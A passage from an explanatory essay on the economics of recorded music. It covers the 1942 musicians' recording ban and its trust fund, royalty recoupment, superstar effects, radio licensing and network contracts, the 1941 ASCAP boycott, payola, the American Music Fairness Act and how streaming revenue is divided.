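Decca settled in September 1943. Mars explains that it was a smaller company and had not been able to stockpile many recordings. Capitol, then also a small label, had settled by the end of that year, according to the University of Maryland Libraries' *The Recording Ban of 1942*. Columbia and RCA Victor, which were affiliated with the CBS and NBC radio networks, held out for another year because they feared the union would ask the networks for similar payments. Meanwhile, the government allowed record companies more shellac, and Decca was recording almost all the new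 songs. The violinist Jascha Heifetz ended a long exclusive contract with RCA Victor and signed with Decca on terms that left him free to record elsewhere, and other artists seemed likely to follow. The War Labor Board ordered the musicians back to work, and in October 1944 President Roosevelt asked Petrillo to comply. Petrillo refused, and Roosevelt took no further action. Columbia and RCA Victor signed in November, more than 27 months into the ban.

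The theatres had bought a machine that could do the orchestra's work every night, while the record companies needed musicians for every new song. The companies could fall back on their old recordings, but these lost value as tastes changed and Decca released new hits. Musicians could still play concerts and live radio during the ban, although those who depended on recording lost a great deal. Rivalry between labels also mattered, because Columbia and RCA Victor would have had little reason to fear losing their artists if Decca had held out with them.

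The companies agreed to pay a quarter of a cent on a 35-cent record, rising to 5 cents on a $2 record and 2.5% of the price of more expensive records. These were small sums. The owner of one song on a 35-cent disc could claim 2 cents under the 1909 Act, eight times the fund's share. But about 600 companies eventually signed, and sales were growing. The fund's income was $1,756,435 in 1946 and about $2 million in 1947, according to Time's *The Pied Piper of Chi*. By the end of 1947 the companies had paid in more than $4.5 million.

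The ban may also have changed popular music. With bands out of the studio, labels promoted singers, which Mars thinks helped Frank Sinatra, Bing Crosby and others replace the big swing bands. Wartime conscription and limits on travel also hurt touring bands, so it is hard to say how much the ban contributed.

### Who received the money, and how Congress responded

The union's local branches used the fund to hire their own members for nearly 19,000 free concerts in schools, parks and veterans' hospitals. In the first round, branches received $10.43 per member, but the three largest received only $2 for each member beyond their first 5,000. Most of the money therefore went outside New York, Chicago and Los Angeles, where most recording took place.

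Recording musicians objected that they had given up more than two years of work and received none of the royalties. According to Time, only about 80,000 of the union's 215,000 members were full-time musicians. Petrillo kept the part-timers loyal by sending them work. The session musician Jay Berliner criticized Petrillo in *Another Take on James Petrillo* (2016), a reply to Mars in Allegro, the New York branch's magazine. Berliner wrote that many musicians in the big cities thought of the fund as money for getting Petrillo re-elected. He also cited a 1956 *Reader's Digest* report that a year's payments of $2.08 million had been spread over 179,000 people, an average of $11.60 each.

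Mars, the New York branch's lawyer, thinks musicians owe Petrillo a huge debt, while Berliner knew some of the musicians who later rebelled, but they agree that the people who made the records did not get the royalties. The arrangement made sense as compensation for lost jobs, since records had displaced café bands and not studio players, but it was a poor way to pay people for their work. The recording musicians gained separately in 1946, when Petrillo negotiated a 37.5% raise for them, to $41.25 for a three-hour session.

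Congress soon restricted what the union could do. In July 1942, a few weeks before the ban, Petrillo had made NBC cancel a series of concerts by a student orchestra from a summer camp at Interlochen, Michigan, arguing that amateurs took airtime from professionals. Leiter thinks the union had almost nothing to gain from this and that it infuriated many members of Congress. The broadcasters' trade association ran a long campaign against Petrillo, supported by most newspapers, many of which owned radio stations. In 1946 Congress passed the Lea Act, which ended the union's practice of making stations pay for stand-by musicians when amateurs or non-members played.

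The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 made it a crime for a union to collect money from employers for work that nobody performed, so the recording fund became illegal. Coal miners had also won a welfare fund, and critics feared that unions in other industries would demand similar funds. Petrillo began a second recording ban on 1 January 1948. It ended in December, when the companies agreed to pay into a new trust fund that the union did not control alone.

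The dispute over who deserved the money lasted longer. In 1958 musicians in Los Angeles, supported by a few from New York, won the right to bargain through a rival union, the Musicians Guild of America. To bring them back, the federation agreed in 1961 that half the money due to the trust fund would go to the musicians who played on the records.

### Advances, royalties and recoupment

A violinist hired for a session earned only the union wage, however many copies the record sold. A featured artist usually had a contract that paid a royalty on each copy sold. The label often paid an advance on these royalties before the record came out. It then kept the artist's royalties until they covered the advance and, in many contracts, the cost of recording, a practice called recoupment. If the royalties fell short, the artist did not have to repay the difference.

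Suppose a label receives $2 from shops for each album. Pressing, selling and song licences cost $1 a copy, and the artist's royalty is 20 cents. The label pays a $5,000 advance and spends $5,000 on recording, and the contract lets it recoup both.

| Copies sold | Royalties credited to the artist | Royalties paid out | Artist's total, with advance | Label's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $5,000 | −$5,000 |
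| 10,000 | $2,000 | $0 | $5,000 | $0 |
| 50,000 | $10,000 | $0 | $5,000 | $40,000 |
| 100,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 | $15,000 | $80,000 |

The label has its money back after 10,000 copies, but the artist gets no further payment until 50,000 have sold. This is because the contract counts only the artist's 20 cents per copy towards the $10,000, and not the 80 cents the label also earns.

Labels defend these terms on the grounds that most records fail. Suppose a label signs ten artists, nine of whom sell 5,000 copies each and one of whom sells 100,000. The label loses $45,000 on the failures and makes $80,000 on the hit, which leaves $35,000 before it pays for offices and staff. The ten artists together receive $60,000. The label keeps 84% of the combined income of label and artist on the hit, but 37% across all ten records. Whether the contract is fair to artists therefore depends a lot on the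 failure rate, which labels know better than artists do.

The contract also determines who gains when records become cheaper to make. If the cost of pressing fell by 20 cents and the label did not cut its price, the label would earn an extra $20,000 on the hit and the artist would earn nothing more. The artist could ask for a higher royalty in the next contract, and would be more likely to get it if other labels were also making offers, as Decca did to Heifetz. Labels usually also owned the recordings, which is why RCA Victor and Columbia could rely on their old catalogues during the ban. Labels still used contracts of this kind in the streaming era, though royalty rates changed.

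### Why a few stars earned so much

The contract divides a record's income, but recording also changed which artists had much income to divide. In 1981 the economist Sherwin Rosen explained how a technology can make a few performers extremely rich without making them better performers. Before recording, the best singer in the country could fill one hall a night, and people in other towns paid to hear local singers. With records, the best singer could reach every town at the cost of pressing more discs, and many people preferred that singer to the local one.

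This works only if listeners cannot make up for lower quality with greater quantity. In the American Economic Association's *Testing the “superstar hypothesis”* (2023), the economist Felix Koenig gives the example of comedy, where hearing two mediocre comedians is much less rewarding than hearing one good show. Where two average workers can do the job of one excellent worker, the excellent worker can earn at most about twice what an average one does.

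Koenig (2021), in *Technical Change and Superstar Effects*, uses a model in which the best performers work on the biggest stages. The share of performers who earn more than an amount w is

(w/w₀)^(−φ/(a + b))

where w₀ is a base income, a and b measure how unequal talent and stages are, and φ measures how hard it is to serve a larger audience. Recording and broadcasting lower φ. Suppose the whole exponent goes from −2 to −1.5 and the base income stays the same. The share of performers who earn more than ten times the base rises from 1 in 100 to about 3 in 100. The share who earn more than a hundred times the base rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, so the biggest proportional increase is at the very top. In practice the base income can fall too, because the stars take audiences away from everyone else.

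Koenig tested the idea with American television. Early stations had to film most of their shows live and near the transmitter, so a new station gave local entertainers a much larger audience. He compared 722 local labour markets, using census data from 1940 to 1970 on actors, athletes, dancers, musicians and other entertainers. Before videotape arrived in 1956, a new station raised the share of local entertainers who were in the top 1% of American earners from about 4% to about 8%. The share earning just below that level rose by about half, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. The number in the middle of the pay range fell, and entertainer employment fell by about 13% in places that could receive a television signal.

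There is good evidence that television caused the rise in top incomes. Koenig tested whether stations had opened in towns where entertainers were already doing well. In 1948 the government stopped issuing licences after it discovered an error in its model of signal interference. Some towns that were next in line had to wait about four years, and their entertainers had no similar rise in top incomes. Neither did doctors, engineers and managers in the towns with stations. After videotape let stations broadcast shows filmed elsewhere, the advantage of having a local station disappeared. The 13% fall in jobs is less certain, with a margin of error from about 1% to about 22%.

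Koenig studied television, which differed from records in some ways. But records also let one performer reach a far larger audience, and what happened to theatre musicians looks similar, with thousands of ordinary jobs lost and about 200 very well-paid ones gained in the film studios. Television did not mainly reward a new kind of talent, since roughly 60% of the stars Koenig traced from a 1950 list back to the 1940 census were already in the top tenth of earners before television arrived.

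## Radio, 1920 to today: networks, songwriters and performers

Regular radio broadcasting began in the United States in 1920. An extra listener cost a station nothing, and stations didn't charge listeners because they came to earn their money from advertisers. Anyone who could afford a receiver could hear an orchestra at home every night. How stations, songwriters and performers divided the advertising money depended on two things that stayed scarce, broadcast licences and national audiences. Licences were scarce because stations on the same frequency interfere with each other, so only a limited number can operate in one area. Advertisers could most easily buy a national audience from a network, a company that sent the same programme by telephone line to stations across the country.

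### Who got the frequencies

In the early 1920s the Commerce Department licensed almost every station that applied and assigned each one a frequency. In 1926 a federal court ruled that the department could not enforce these assignments. Stations moved to better frequencies and raised their power, and listeners in some cities heard several at once. Congress responded with the Radio Act of 1927, which created the Federal Radio Commission to license stations in the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". Licences were free and lasted three years at most, and a station could not own its frequency.

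In 1928 the commission rearranged the whole band, setting aside 40 of the 90 channels for powerful stations that would each have a channel to themselves at night. Most other stations had to share. When two stations wanted the same hours, the commission favoured stations with general programming over those run by one group, such as a union or a church, and commercial stations usually won. Colleges ran 95 stations in 1927 and fewer than half as many by 1930.

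The historian Robert McChesney, in *Telecommunications, Mass Media, and Democracy* (1993), argued that Americans never chose commercial radio in an open debate. The commission made the important decisions with little public attention, and the educators, unions and religious groups who objected had to fight a system already in place. In 1934 Senators Robert Wagner and Henry Hatfield proposed reserving a quarter of all channels for non-profit stations. The National Association of Broadcasters (NAB), the stations' trade association, lobbied hard against the proposal, and the Senate rejected it 42 to 23. The Communications Act of 1934 kept the licensing system almost unchanged under a new body, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Congress asked the FCC to study reserved channels, and in January 1935 it advised against them.

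The economist Thomas Hazlett gave a different explanation in *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum* (1990). Late in 1926 an Illinois court had protected a Chicago station from a rival that moved too close to its frequency, because the first station was already using it. Hazlett argued that such rulings could have ended the interference by turning established use into a property right that owners could sell. Congress prevented this by making every licensee give up any claim to own a frequency. In Hazlett's view, the large stations were content because they got their channels free and the commission kept newcomers out, for instance by deciding not to widen the band to make room for more stations. He thought politicians were content too, because stations that needed to renew their licences had a reason to stay on good terms with them. A later article by Hazlett, David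 Porter and Vernon Smith, *Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase*, also considers rent-seeking, the pursuit of income through political favours, as a reason governments were slow to accept property rights in the airwaves.

McChesney wanted more public channels and Hazlett wanted private ones, but they agree that established commercial stations received a valuable asset for free and that the law then protected them from competitors. *Radio Regulation Revisited* (Moss and Fein, 2003) puts more weight on many lawmakers' stated fear that whoever owned the airwaves would have too much power over public opinion. That fear is compatible with the result McChesney and Hazlett describe, and it helps explain why Congress kept the power to refuse a licence, which the FCC later used against the networks.

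### The networks and their affiliates

By the late 1930s two companies dominated American radio. NBC, which belonged to the radio manufacturer RCA, ran two networks, called Red and Blue, and CBS ran one. The FCC's *Report on Chain Broadcasting* (1941) found that in 1938 NBC and CBS owned or had contracts with 267 of the country's 660 commercial stations, including 28 of the 30 that could broadcast full-time at the highest power.

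Advertisers paid NBC and CBS $44.3 million for network time that year. The networks kept 73% and paid the other 27% to 253 affiliates, the independently owned stations that carried their programmes. This split exaggerates the networks' advantage, because they also supplied affiliates with unsponsored programmes and telephone connections at no separate charge. Profits are a better guide. The 327 stations that were affiliated with a national network but not owned by one earned about $30,000 each on average, while the 310 stations without a network lost $149,000 between them. Networks picked stations with good frequencies, and some of these would have made money alone. Still, a typical affiliate would probably have earned very little without a network.

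NBC and CBS together had an operating income of $9.28 million, slightly more than the value of all the equipment and other tangible property they used for broadcasting. The networks defended this by saying that they were service businesses, whose profits did not depend on investment. This is partly right, since a network's skill in making programmes and selling time does not appear in its accounts as equipment. But few firms earn the full value of their equipment every year unless something keeps competitors out.

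From 1936, the standard NBC and CBS contracts bound a station for five years but the network for only one. An affiliate could not carry another national network's programmes. CBS could claim nearly any hour of an affiliate's day with 28 days' notice, and NBC had similar rights over specified hours. If an NBC affiliate replaced a network programme with a local one that paid better, it had to give NBC the difference.

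NBC did not always bar its affiliates from carrying other networks' programmes. In 1931 its president boasted that only the quality of its programmes held its stations together. A third network, Mutual, started in 1934 as a cooperative of stations, and some NBC affiliates began to carry its programmes. NBC added an exclusivity clause to its contracts in 1936. In 1939 Mutual won the sole right to broadcast baseball's World Series, with the razor company Gillette as sponsor, and offered the broadcasts to stations everywhere. NBC and CBS reminded their affiliates of their contracts, and the FCC found that thousands of people could not hear the games.

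NBC defended its exclusivity clause by arguing that it paid for concerts and other unsponsored programmes to build an audience, which a rival could then use for free. The FCC answered that NBC had supplied such programmes for about ten years before adopting the clause.

Affiliates' share of revenue nevertheless grew. In 1928 NBC paid its affiliates $1.49 million but charged them $0.77 million for unsponsored programmes, which left them about 10% of its time sales. By 1940 it had dropped nearly all such charges and was paying them 28%. The FCC's figures don't show why. NBC and CBS both wanted good stations, and a station whose contract was about to end could use one network's interest to seek better terms from the other, so the restrictions may have slowed the affiliates' gains without stopping them.

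In May 1941 the FCC announced that it would refuse a licence to any station whose network contract was exclusive or ran for more than a year. It would also refuse one to any station affiliated with a company that ran two networks covering the same area. The rules applied to stations because the FCC did not license networks. The networks sued and lost in the Supreme Court in 1943. NBC sold its Blue network, which became ABC.

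### Agents who were also employers

Both companies also managed performers. An agent earns a commission for getting an artist a high fee, while a network that hires the artist wants to pay a low one. NBC's artists' bureau had more than 350 people under contract in 1938. CBS owned most of one agency, with about 120 concert artists, and all of another, with about 110 radio artists. The FCC recorded that the radio artists' agency made a profit of $82,671 on revenue of $194,757 in a year, and that independent agents complained of unfair competition.

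It is hard to say how much the artists lost. CBS's concert agency booked more appearances on NBC than on CBS, so it did more than supply its owner with cheap talent. Still, complaining would have been risky for an artist whose agent also controlled many of the best-paid jobs. A month after the FCC criticised the arrangement, CBS sold its radio agency to the Music Corporation of America for a reported $250,000, according to Time, and NBC soon arranged to sell its own bureau.

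### ASCAP and the 1941 boycott

Songwriters had a legal right that performers lacked. Since 1897 American law had required anyone who performed a song in public to get the owner's consent. No songwriter could visit every theatre and dance hall, so in 1914 Victor Herbert and others founded the American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers (ASCAP). It sold blanket licences, which cover every work in a catalogue for one fee, and divided the income among its members. From 1932 it charged radio stations 5% of their advertising revenue. At that time it licensed 80% of the music on the air, according to a filing by the Radio Music License Committee and Digital Media Association (2019), which represent radio stations and streaming services.

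Broadcasters disliked the form of the licence as well as the price. In its 1940 pamphlet *Portrait of a "Protector"*, the NAB complained that stations had to pay a percentage of all their income, even from news programmes, and had to pay for ASCAP's whole catalogue however little of it they used. Once a station had paid the fee, it could play more ASCAP songs at no extra charge, so it had little reason to buy anyone else's.

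In the pamphlet, the NAB also attacked how ASCAP divided its money. By its account, ASCAP spent a third on management in 1938, paid a third to 137 publishers and paid a third to writers, with about 280 writers receiving 97% of the writers' share. The NAB was campaigning against ASCAP, so its percentages call for some caution. Even so, a society founded by creators was paying publishers as much as it paid all its writers, and it admitted only writers who had already published five successful songs.

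In 1940 ASCAP asked for higher fees, but accounts differ on how much higher. Radio World's *This Boycott Changed American Music* reports that ASCAP wanted to triple its fees, and a textbook chapter, *World War II and the ASCAP and Musicians Strikes*, gives the new rate as 15%. According to the 2019 filing, the fee would have more than doubled. Time's *Radio*, written in May 1941, reported that ASCAP was asking the networks for 7.5%. The estimates a BMI executive gave to a broadcasters' convention, printed in the trade magazine Broadcasting (1942), fit Time's figure best.

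| Payments by the radio industry | Estimate |
|---|---|
| To ASCAP, 1940 | $5.2 million |
| To ASCAP, 1941, if the 5% rate had continued | $6.6 million |
| To ASCAP, 1941, on ASCAP's proposed terms | $9 million |
| To ASCAP, 1942, on contracts signed | $2.5 million |
| To BMI, 1942 | $1.5 million |

If 5% of the 1941 business was $6.6 million, then $9 million was about 6.8%. Though broadcasters had good reason to exaggerate ASCAP's demand, even their own estimate was well below double the old rate. But the networks faced a steeper rise than small stations. In May 1941 the NAB (1941) calculated that networks would pay far more than in 1940 even under a reduced offer from ASCAP, which suggests that the old licences had not covered much of the networks' income.

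In 1939 broadcasters founded Broadcast Music, Inc. (BMI) to build a catalogue that could substitute for ASCAP's. From 1 January 1941 the networks and most stations stopped playing ASCAP songs. Time magazine put ASCAP's catalogue at two million works and BMI's at 200,000, with very few hits. Stations filled the gap with songs that were out of copyright, such as Stephen Foster's "Jeanie with the Light Brown Hair", and with Latin American music. They also played country music and blues, which ASCAP had largely ignored.

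Despite its large catalogue, ASCAP depended heavily on radio, which by the NAB's figures had supplied $26 million of the $47 million it collected between 1923 and 1940. Theatres and dance halls still paid, but ASCAP had lost its biggest customers, the broadcasters, and listeners were getting used to other songs. By May 1942, according to BMI's general manager, two-thirds of the music on the air came from outside ASCAP.

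As in the musicians' recording ban, a smaller company settled first. Mutual agreed in May 1941 to pay ASCAP 3% of its network receipts, rising later to 3.5%, and got ASCAP's songs back months before its rivals. Its stations approved the deal by one vote more than it needed, after the general manager spent a Sunday telephoning owners. NBC and CBS held out until the autumn and got lower rates, 2.75% for network programmes and 2.25% for local ones. Broadcasting reported that they then asked affiliates to return 2.75% of the money the networks paid them, so the stations bore part of the cost.

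With equal bargaining weights, the rule set out at the start gives ASCAP half of V plus half the difference between its outside option and the broadcasters'. If V stayed the same, the fall in the fee from 5% of revenue to about 2.5% means that this difference moved against ASCAP by about 5% of revenue. BMI raised the broadcasters' outside option, and the loss of radio income showed how low ASCAP's was. *Broadcasting* reported that ASCAP and BMI together would receive 30% less in 1942 than ASCAP alone had in 1940, although the rounded sums it printed give a drop of 23%. The stations' revenue was growing over this period.

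But in late December 1940 the Justice Department also announced criminal antitrust proceedings against ASCAP, BMI, NBC and CBS. Thurman Arnold, who ran the antitrust division, thought BMI potentially more dangerous than ASCAP because the companies behind it controlled the airwaves. In early 1941 ASCAP and BMI each signed a consent decree, a settlement that a court enforces. ASCAP had to offer licences for single programmes as well as blanket ones, and its members became free to license their songs directly. These terms weakened ASCAP regardless of the value of BMI's catalogue. The 2019 filing credits the decree with the lower rate, but the groups that wrote it were asking the Justice Department to keep the decree. No evidence separates the decree's effect on the rate from the effect of competition from BMI. The local rate of 2.25% then lasted nearly two decades.

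Later amendments gave a federal court the power to set the fee when the two sides cannot agree. Publishers and songwriters' societies complain that the decrees hold their rates down, much as the 2-cent licence did for records. Stations answer that without the decrees they would have to accept any price, because they now need a licence from every society to play current hits. The decrees are still in force. According to the NAB, as reported in Next TV's *NAB to DOJ*, radio stations pay songwriters and publishers $350 million a year.

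Songwriters as a group lost income in 1941, but some country and blues writers began to earn money from radio for the first time. ASCAP, a monopoly that bargained well for its members, had kept them out. Broadcasters broke the monopoly to save money. BMI signed these writers, and hundreds of stations began to pay for their songs.

### Songs earn royalties, recordings do not

When an American AM or FM station plays a record, it pays the songwriter and the publisher but not the singer, the band or the label. In the 1920s and 1930s this mattered less, because most broadcast music was live and stations paid musicians for each performance. Once stations switched to records, performers had nothing to bargain with. The copyright that recordings gained in 1972 let owners stop people from copying a record but not from playing it on the air. In 1995 Congress added a right to payment for some digital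 transmissions, including internet radio, and left ordinary broadcasts out.

Broadcasters justify the exemption by arguing that airplay sells records and concert tickets, so performers and labels already benefit from it. This was true for most of the twentieth century, when a listener who liked a song had to buy it to hear it on demand. But songwriters also earn more when a record sells, and stations have paid them since the 1920s, so promotion can't explain why performers get no royalties. Songwriters got their right in 1897, before there was a broadcasting industry to oppose it, while performers have been asking for theirs against the opposition of the NAB.

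### Payola

The best evidence for the promotion argument is that music companies have paid to get their songs on the air, a practice known as payola. In 1942, speakers at the broadcasters' convention complained that publishers were bribing bandleaders and singers to perform particular songs on radio, and estimated the bribes at half a million dollars a year. Respectable publishers said they had to join in because their competitors were doing it. The half million was about an eighth of what stations were expected to pay ASCAP and BMI that year. Publishers were therefore paying for airplay, but more money still went from stations to songwriters, because songwriters had a legal right to it.

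Records had no such right, and the money there went mainly to the people who chose what to play. In the 1950s, labels paid disc jockeys to play their records. Alan Freed, one of the best-known disc jockeys, lost his job in a 1959 scandal over these payments, and in 1960 Congress made it a crime to accept payment for airplay without telling the audience.

The economist Ronald Coase defended payola in *Payola in Radio and Television Broadcasting* (1979), which traced it back to publishers who paid vaudeville singers in the 1890s. He argued that if airplay sells records, it is natural for stations to charge for it. Labels would pay most for the records they expected to be popular, which gives stations useful information, and a station that took money for bad records would lose its audience. He also argued that bans mainly helped established music companies, which all wanted to stop spending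 money on airplay but could not trust each other to stop. *Payola Case*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes the law professor Josh Wright making the same argument about a later settlement won by Eliot Spitzer, New York's attorney general.

Coase's critics point out that listeners take a disc jockey's choices for honest recommendations, and that a small label may not have the cash to compete. These are good reasons to require disclosure. The critics agree with Coase about who held the scarce asset, since labels bribe disc jockeys only when it is worth paying for more airtime than a record would get on its own.

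Payola mostly bought airtime for new records, though. A station that attracts listeners with 1960s hits needs those particular recordings, and airplay does little for a retired singer with no tour to sell. If the law let the owners of these recordings refuse airplay, the station might well have to pay them. The promotion argument, though strong for an unknown band, is therefore weak for the old songs that fill many stations' schedules.

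### The American Music Fairness Act

Performers and labels have tried for decades to change the law. The current bill, the American Music Fairness Act, would require AM and FM stations to pay the owner of a recording when they play it. The federal judges who already set rates for internet radio would set the fee, and small stations would pay a low flat sum each year, according to PolicySoup's *American Music Fairness Act of 2025* (2025). The money would go to performers and labels, in addition to what stations already pay for songs. An earlier version passed the House Judiciary Committee without a recorded vote against it but never became law. The NAB argues that the fee would lead to job losses at local stations and make it harder for new artists to be heard. When the committee voted on the earlier version, more than 250 members of Congress had sponsored a resolution supporting the broadcasters,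 according to Radio Online's *Judiciary Committee to Markup American Music Fairness Act*.

A Senate committee held a hearing on the current bill in December 2025, which the broadcasting lawyer David Oxenford described in *Congressional Hearing on American Music Fairness Act Proposing New Music Royalty* (2025). In July 2026 Gene Simmons of Kiss and 57 other artists called on Congress to pass it. Houghton (2026), in *58 Music Icons Demand Action As $300M US Royalty Cut Looms*, reported that $300 million a year in royalties was at risk. That month the bill had about a dozen co-sponsors, according to ArtistDirect's *Broadcasters Push AM Radio in Cars While Fighting New Royalty Bill in Congress* (2026), while a bill that broadcasters want, which would require an AM radio in every new car, had 370 co-sponsors. Supporters of the royalty had tried to tie the two bills together so that broadcasters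 could not get one without the other. The NAB's president, Curtis LeGeyt, said the attempt was getting little traction and that there had been "no movement" in talks with the record industry.

The House has since passed the AM radio bill, John (2026) reported at the start of October in *U.S. House Advances Legislation for AM Radio in All Vehicles*. The royalty bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

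## Streaming, 1999 to 2026: labels, platforms and musicians

An American radio station can play a record without asking its owner, but a streaming service that lets people choose what to hear, such as Spotify, needs a licence for the recording as well as one for the song. The label that controls the recording can refuse, and this power has shaped how labels, platforms and musicians divide the income from streaming. That power was worth much less for about fifteen years after 1999, because anyone with an internet connection could copy the music for free.

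### From CDs to subscriptions

Napster, a program that let people copy songs from each other's computers, appeared in 1999, near the peak of CD sales. At first, listeners took nearly all the gain from free copying. Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, calculated in its *Music and streaming final report* (2022) that inflation-adjusted UK revenue from recorded music fell from £1,868 million in 2001 to £761 million in 2015. Legal downloads, such as those from Apple's iTunes store, slowed the decline only a little.

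Spotify opened in Britain in 2008. Subscribers paid a flat monthly fee to hear almost any recording, and others could listen free with advertisements. By 2021 UK recorded music revenue had recovered to £1,115 million, still 40% below the 2001 figure. The standard subscription stayed at about £9.99 a month, so its price fell by more than 20% after inflation between 2009 and 2021, according to the CMA's *Executive summary* (2022).

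The recovery was worldwide. WIPO's *IFPI looks at a decade of digital transformation in the music industry* puts global revenue at $14 billion in 2014. Music Business Worldwide's *Global recorded music revenues hit $31.7B in 2025, up 6.4% YoY* puts it at $31.7 billion in 2025, up 6.4% on the year before, with 837 million people using paid subscriptions. Neither total is adjusted for inflation. Streaming brought in more than $22 billion, or 69.6% of the 2025 total, according to the *Global Music Report 2026* (2026) from the IFPI, the labels' international trade body.

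### Why the big catalogues kept their leverage

By the time revenue recovered, a musician could put a track on every major service for a small fee. Spotify was adding about 60,000 tracks a day in 2021, and the number of artists with plays in Britain doubled from about 200,000 in 2014 to 400,000 in 2020. Even so, the three largest labels, Universal, Sony and Warner, known as the majors, kept almost the same share of UK streams, with 76% in 2015 and 75% in 2021.

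The CMA attributed this to a lack of substitutes. A record shop in a dispute with Universal could stock other records instead, but a streaming service sells access to everything, and a subscriber who can't find a favourite singer can switch to a rival at the end of the month. In 2021 the majors controlled the recordings of 92% of the top 1,000 singles in Britain. Each of them could therefore badly damage a service by withdrawing its music, although none had a monopoly. The label would lose income too, but some of the departing subscribers would keep playing its music on other services.

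The flat fee also gives labels less reason to undercut each other. A cheaper album sells more copies in a shop, but a subscriber pays the same whatever they play, so a label that charged a service less would gain few extra listeners.

Old recordings matter more on streaming services than they did in shops, which had limited space and stocked mostly recent music. Music more than a year old rose from 76% of UK streams in 2017 to 86% in 2021. A new label can sign new singers, but it can get the hits of the 1970s only by buying them from their owners. A catalogue of old recordings is a complementary asset in Teece's sense, and cheap distribution made it more valuable.

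Many of the majors' contracts oblige a streaming service to carry the label's whole catalogue. Some guarantee the label a rate at least as high as any competitor's, or a share of the places on certain playlists roughly equal to its share of plays. A few let the label reopen the deal if the service starts signing artists itself and comes to own more than a set share of the music on its platform. The CMA thought that removing these clauses would achieve little, because services would still need all three majors' catalogues.

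As streaming services grew, their share of UK streaming revenue rose from 26% in 2017 to 32% in 2021, still below the 41% they kept in 2008. The major labels took stakes in Spotify when it launched. Warner later sold its stake for $504 million and paid its artists royalties on the proceeds. Sony sold about half of its stake and shared roughly $250 million with its artists and the labels it distributed.

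### One subscription payment

When a British subscriber paid £9.99 for a month of streaming in 2021, value added tax at 20% took £1.66 and left about £8.33. On average, the service kept 32% of this, the owners of recordings received 53% and the owners of songs received 15%. Osborne (2023), in *Songwriters vs. the recording industry*, collected the typical contract terms for dividing the recording and song money. Under these terms, artists received 26.3% of the recording money, of which about 4 points went to the studio producer. Songwriters received 84% of the song money, after a collecting society had taken a 10% fee on half of it.

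The table applies these terms to one payment and compares two singer-songwriters. One has deals with a major label and a publisher, and the other releases and publishes the music alone and needs no outside producer. Each column treats every track in the pool as if it had the same kind of deal.

| Recipient | Label and publisher | Self-release |
|---|---|---|
| Streaming service | £2.66 | £2.66 |
| Label | £3.25 | – |
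| Studio producer | £0.18 | – |
| Performer | £0.98 | £4.41 |
| Publisher | £0.19 | – |
| Songwriter | £1.00 | £1.19 |
| Collecting society | £0.06 | £0.06 |

The self-releasing singer still has to pay for recording, promotion and a distributor, which usually charges a fixed fee. The label's £3.25 also has to cover marketing, staff and failed records. Independent labels often pay artists better than majors do. Across the market in 2021, labels kept 37% of streaming revenue and artists received about 16%.

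A singer with a major-label deal gets about 22% of the recording revenue, so the label has to multiply the singer's plays by about four and a half to match the income from a self-release. This comparison leaves out the label's advance, which the singer's royalties must first repay, and the costs the label covers. A label may well bring an unknown singer that many more plays. It is less likely to do so for a singer who already has a large online following, and that singer can use the option of self-releasing to negotiate better terms.

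The subscriber's payment does not go directly to the musicians they listen to. Most services put all the money into a royalty pool and divide it by share of plays:

payment to a recording = recording pool × (its plays ÷ all plays)

Suppose a service has two subscribers. One plays a folk band 100 times in a month, and the other plays a pop star 900 times. £8.82 of their payments goes into the recording pool. The folk band's recordings earn 10% of it, 88p, and the pop star's earn £7.94. If each subscriber's money went only to the music they played, each act's recordings would earn £4.41. Critics say the pool favours the most popular music and should be replaced. The alternative would move money between musicians without adding any.

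Because the fee is flat, each play earns less as people listen more. The CMA estimated that 12 million UK plays in a year earned a major-label artist about £12,000. At the average royalty rate, the label would have received about £46,000 for those plays, and a self-releasing artist could have kept nearly all of that. Fewer than 1% of artists get that many plays. The top 0.4% of artists had 63% to 65% of UK plays from 2014 to 2020, even as the number of artists doubled.

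### The UK competition study

In July 2021 a House of Commons committee reported "fundamental, structural problems within the recorded music industry" and called for "a complete reset" of streaming. It also asked for a study of the major labels' power, which the Competition and Markets Authority carried out in 2022.

The CMA found that the majors' UK recording businesses had operating margins mostly between 10% and 20%, which had risen as streaming replaced CDs. It also compared the labels' return on the capital they used with the cost of raising that capital, about 9% a year. Sony's return was below 10% in every year from 2017 to 2021, and Warner's was between 10% and 20%. The CMA found no evidence of profits far above the cost of capital over a long period.

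This conclusion does not cover Universal, the largest of the three, because Universal valued its assets so low in its accounts that the CMA could not calculate a credible return. The measure can also miss rents, because much of a label's capital consists of music rights that it bought. If a label paid a high price for a catalogue because the catalogue would earn a rent, the return on that price will look ordinary, and the rent will have gone to the seller.

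Musicians would also gain if labels gave up their ordinary profit as well as any excess. An operating margin of 15%, the middle of the CMA's range, would be about 66p of the £4.41 in the table. If the label gave all of this to the performer, the performer's 98p would rise by about two-thirds, to £1.64. The average UK artist with a major earned only about £2,000 from UK streaming in 2021, before repaying any advance, and the same increase would bring that to a little over £3,000.

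New artists' contracts improved over the period. The CMA collected the terms of every album or other multi-track deal that the majors signed with artists new to the label.

| | 2012 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Average royalty rate | 19.7% | 23.3% |
| Contracts giving the label permanent ownership | 66% | 26.4% |
| Average number of releases the artist must commit to | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| Average advance, in 2021 prices | £147,500 | £153,200 |
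| Number of contracts | 150 | 110 |

These terms improved, which would be hard to explain if labels had set them without regard to artists' alternatives, as the lunch-money argument suggests. The CMA credits the wider choice of ways to release music. But part of the improvement may come from a change in which artists sign the deals shown in the table. The table leaves out single-track deals, and the majors signed far more of these in 2021 than in 2012. If less established artists moved to such deals, the average for the remaining deals would rise even if nobody got a better offer. Rates for all UK artists with the majors, old and new, rose more slowly, from 25.0% in 2017 to 26.3% in 2021.

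By law, the CMA can open a full investigation if it reasonably suspects that something in a market restricts competition. It decided that all four markets it had studied met this test, but it did not open an investigation. It thought the suspected problems were too small, and that measures such as breaking up the majors were unlikely to release more money for musicians and might make things worse for listeners. It considered how to divide the existing money a question for the government. Of the 75 responses to its provisional decision, 50 opposed it and five supported it, including those of all three majors.

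### What musicians and MPs objected to

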